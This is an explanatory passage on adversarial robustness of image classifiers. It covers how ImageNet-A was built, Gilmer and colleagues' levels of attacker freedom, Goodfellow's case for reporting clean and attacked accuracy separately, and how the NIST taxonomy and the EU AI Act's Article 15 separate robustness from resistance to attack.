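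Of the 81,413 dragonfly photographs downloaded, 8,925 (about one in nine) passed the ResNet-50 filter, 1,452 were shortlisted and 80 were included in the dataset. If the users' labels were right, someone free to submit any real photograph of a dragonfly would need about nine attempts to find one that fooled both networks thoroughly enough to pass the filter.

ImageNet-A is natural if judged by where the pixels came from, but adversarial if judged by how the pictures were chosen. If natural distribution shift means a difference that nobody chose in order to cause errors, ImageNet-A falls outside it. ResNet-50 fails on ImageNet-A because the pictures were selected to make it fail, so that failure does not measure its error rate on ordinary pictures of dragonflies.

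DenseNet-121, which played no part in the selection, classified only about 2% of the photographs correctly, whereas ordinary classifiers of the time usually reached at least 90% on ImageNet's own pictures of these classes. If its errors had been independent of ResNet-50's, the selection would hardly have lowered its accuracy. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that people classify about 90% of the photographs correctly, so most are clear enough to recognize. The networks evidently shared weaknesses, much as 14 CiPer variants may spoil the same pictures. These accuracies are for networks of the 2010s and don't indicate how current models would perform.

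Part of the accuracy drop on ImageNet-A may come from the change in image source. Hendrycks and colleagues used the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how much the statistics of two sets of pictures differ in a network's feature space. The distance was about 1 between ImageNet's validation and test sets, and 50 between ImageNet-A and either of them. The larger distance reflects both the new websites and the decision to keep only images that the classifier got wrong. Scores on the downloaded photographs before filtering would separate these two effects.

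Adversarial training lowered accuracy on ImageNet-A. Hendrycks and colleagues saw networks confuse objects with their usual surroundings, for example by linking hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds. Protection against small pixel changes is unlikely to correct that confusion.

### Must an attacker keep the change small?

Much of the research on defences assumes that an attacker receives a random picture and may change it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues argue that this rule rarely describes a real security problem. They call any input that an attacker designed to cause a mistake an adversarial example, and distinguish five levels of freedom:

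- The altered picture must be indistinguishable from a given original.
- The attacker may change the original visibly but must preserve its content.
- The attacker may submit anything that looks like a genuine input.
- The input must carry some content, such as an advertisement in a spam message, but the attacker can build it from scratch.
- The attacker may submit anything at all.

They found plausible targets for every level except the strictest. Someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past a program that recognises the broadcast, but can crop the video obviously because viewers will put up with that to see the fight. Likewise, a vandal who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which takes less skill than computing a subtle sticker.

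Later evidence from real attacks fits this argument. The NIST taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) reports that ID.me, a face recognition service, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, used deepfakes or held up pictures of someone else. As with the cropped and blurred phishing pages, the attackers used simple, often visible changes.

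An attacker with this much freedom has no reason to stop at φ = 1 or to care about PSNR. They could blur a forbidden photograph heavily to get it past a filter, as long as people could still recognise it. Accuracy under mild CiPer settings therefore overstates how well a classifier would withstand this attacker.

An attacker who can choose the picture may not need to alter it. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary pictures and hopes for an error. In the CiPer experiments, VGG-16 misclassified 25.2% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, so this attack would need about four attempts on average. CiPer raised the error rate to 42.6%, which reduces the average to between two and three. Against a classifier this weak, CiPer saves the attacker one or two attempts.

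Many defences reduce accuracy on clean images, which makes the test set attack easier. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that a defence that raises ordinary test error should count as making a system less secure unless its designers can justify the trade-off.

### The case for two separate scores

Ian Goodfellow, one of five authors on Gilmer and colleagues' paper, uses his own section to dispute part of its argument, which might suggest replacing both kinds of test with one broad measure of error. His co-authors hold that a classifier with errors in a larger volume of the input space should be easier to attack. Goodfellow replies that volume seldom matters. FGSM's perturbations occupy zero volume, yet an attacker using it against an undefended model will find an error for most pictures. For security, he writes, it matters whether errors are easy to find, recur reliably and appear in many models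 at once.

An average score does not show any of these properties. A classifier that fails on one noisy image in a million would score almost perfectly on a corruption test, but an attacker who found that image could use it repeatedly.

Goodfellow recommends weighing clean and attacked accuracy by how often an attacker is likely to be present, which requires both numbers. Suppose that an ordinary network classifies 95% of clean pictures correctly and no attacked ones. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 87.3% on clean pictures and 45.8% under twenty steps of PGD. If a share q of the inputs comes from attackers, the two networks are equally accurate when

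95(1 − q) = 87.3(1 − q) + 45.8q

which gives q = 14%. Below that share the ordinary network makes fewer mistakes. In a comparison that Goodfellow cites, one defence became worthwhile when attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time, while another was never the best choice. That comparison used a ten-step attack, and the thresholds could shift under a stronger one.

The two scores also have different sources of error. A corruption test on random pictures has sampling error, which shrinks as the test set grows. A worst-case score depends on how well the attack searches, and a larger test set doesn't correct a poor search. By 2018, three re-examinations had shown that 18 published defences were weaker than first reported. Combining the two scores would mix a fairly reliable number with one that may be far too optimistic.

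The case for separate scores is stronger, but both scores can use the same image changes. The same blur can serve as a corruption at a fixed strength and as an attack when someone searches for a strength that makes the classifier fail. Gilmer and colleagues suggest a useful intermediate test, in which a classifier is trained on some families of harmless changes and tested on others, to see whether it copes with changes its designers did not expect. CiPer's filters could form one such family.

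### How NIST and the EU draw the line

The glossary of the NIST report by Vassilev and colleagues defines an adversarial example as a "modified testing sample" that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave. This definition doesn't require an attacker, so on its own it would include a photograph that somebody darkened by accident. The main text, however, describes an evasion attack as one in which an adversary sets out to produce such samples, often with only a minimal perturbation. The report excludes failures outside adversarial use, such as plain inaccuracy, and uses a separate term, "out-of-distribution", for data collected at another time and possibly under other conditions.

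By these definitions, CiPer is evasion whenever an attacker uses it, even with fixed settings. ImageNet-A is not evasion, because nobody modified its photographs. The taxonomy is based on intent and modification, and it omits dependence on the classifier, which distinguishes a corruption test from a search.

The EU's AI Act relies on intent more directly. Article 15 covers only high-risk systems, which include AI in medical devices and some uses in law enforcement. In the European Commission's *Article 15*, paragraph 4 requires these systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. Paragraph 5 requires them to be resilient to unauthorised third parties who exploit a system's vulnerabilities to alter its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, this includes measures against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make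 a mistake", which the Act calls adversarial examples or model evasion.

The wording sets no limit on the size of the change and does not mention gradients or queries. Blur from a dirty lens would therefore fall under paragraph 4, but the same blur would fall under paragraph 5 if an outsider added it to fool the system. A photograph that an attacker selected, as in ImageNet-A, is harder to place because it is unclear whether choosing an input counts as designing it.

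In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) read the two paragraphs the same way, placing unintentional causes under robustness and deliberate ones under cybersecurity. They call the split artificial because the EU's earlier Cybersecurity Act covers both kinds of cause. They also note that "as resilient as possible" is stricter than "resilient", perhaps because a provider has more control over faults than over attackers. On that reading, a provider has a slightly stronger duty to cope with the dirty lens than with an attacker's copy of its effect.

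Writing on EU AI regulation is still inconsistent about whether "robustness" includes resistance to attack. EU guidelines from 2019 placed resistance to attack under technical robustness, and Nolte and colleagues trace the present division between the two to the Commission's first draft of the AI Act. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) still uses "robustness" for resistance to deliberate interference under Article 15, and covers non-adversarial robustness elsewhere. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) lists lack of robustness and vulnerability to attack as separate risks. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) considers the Act's definition of robustness too vague, even with technical standards in preparation.

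Article 15 does not yet bind providers of high-risk systems, because the EU postponed the rules in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act, which include it, through an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review, the rules will apply to stand-alone systems, such as those used in law enforcement, from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI built into products under EU safety law, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas.
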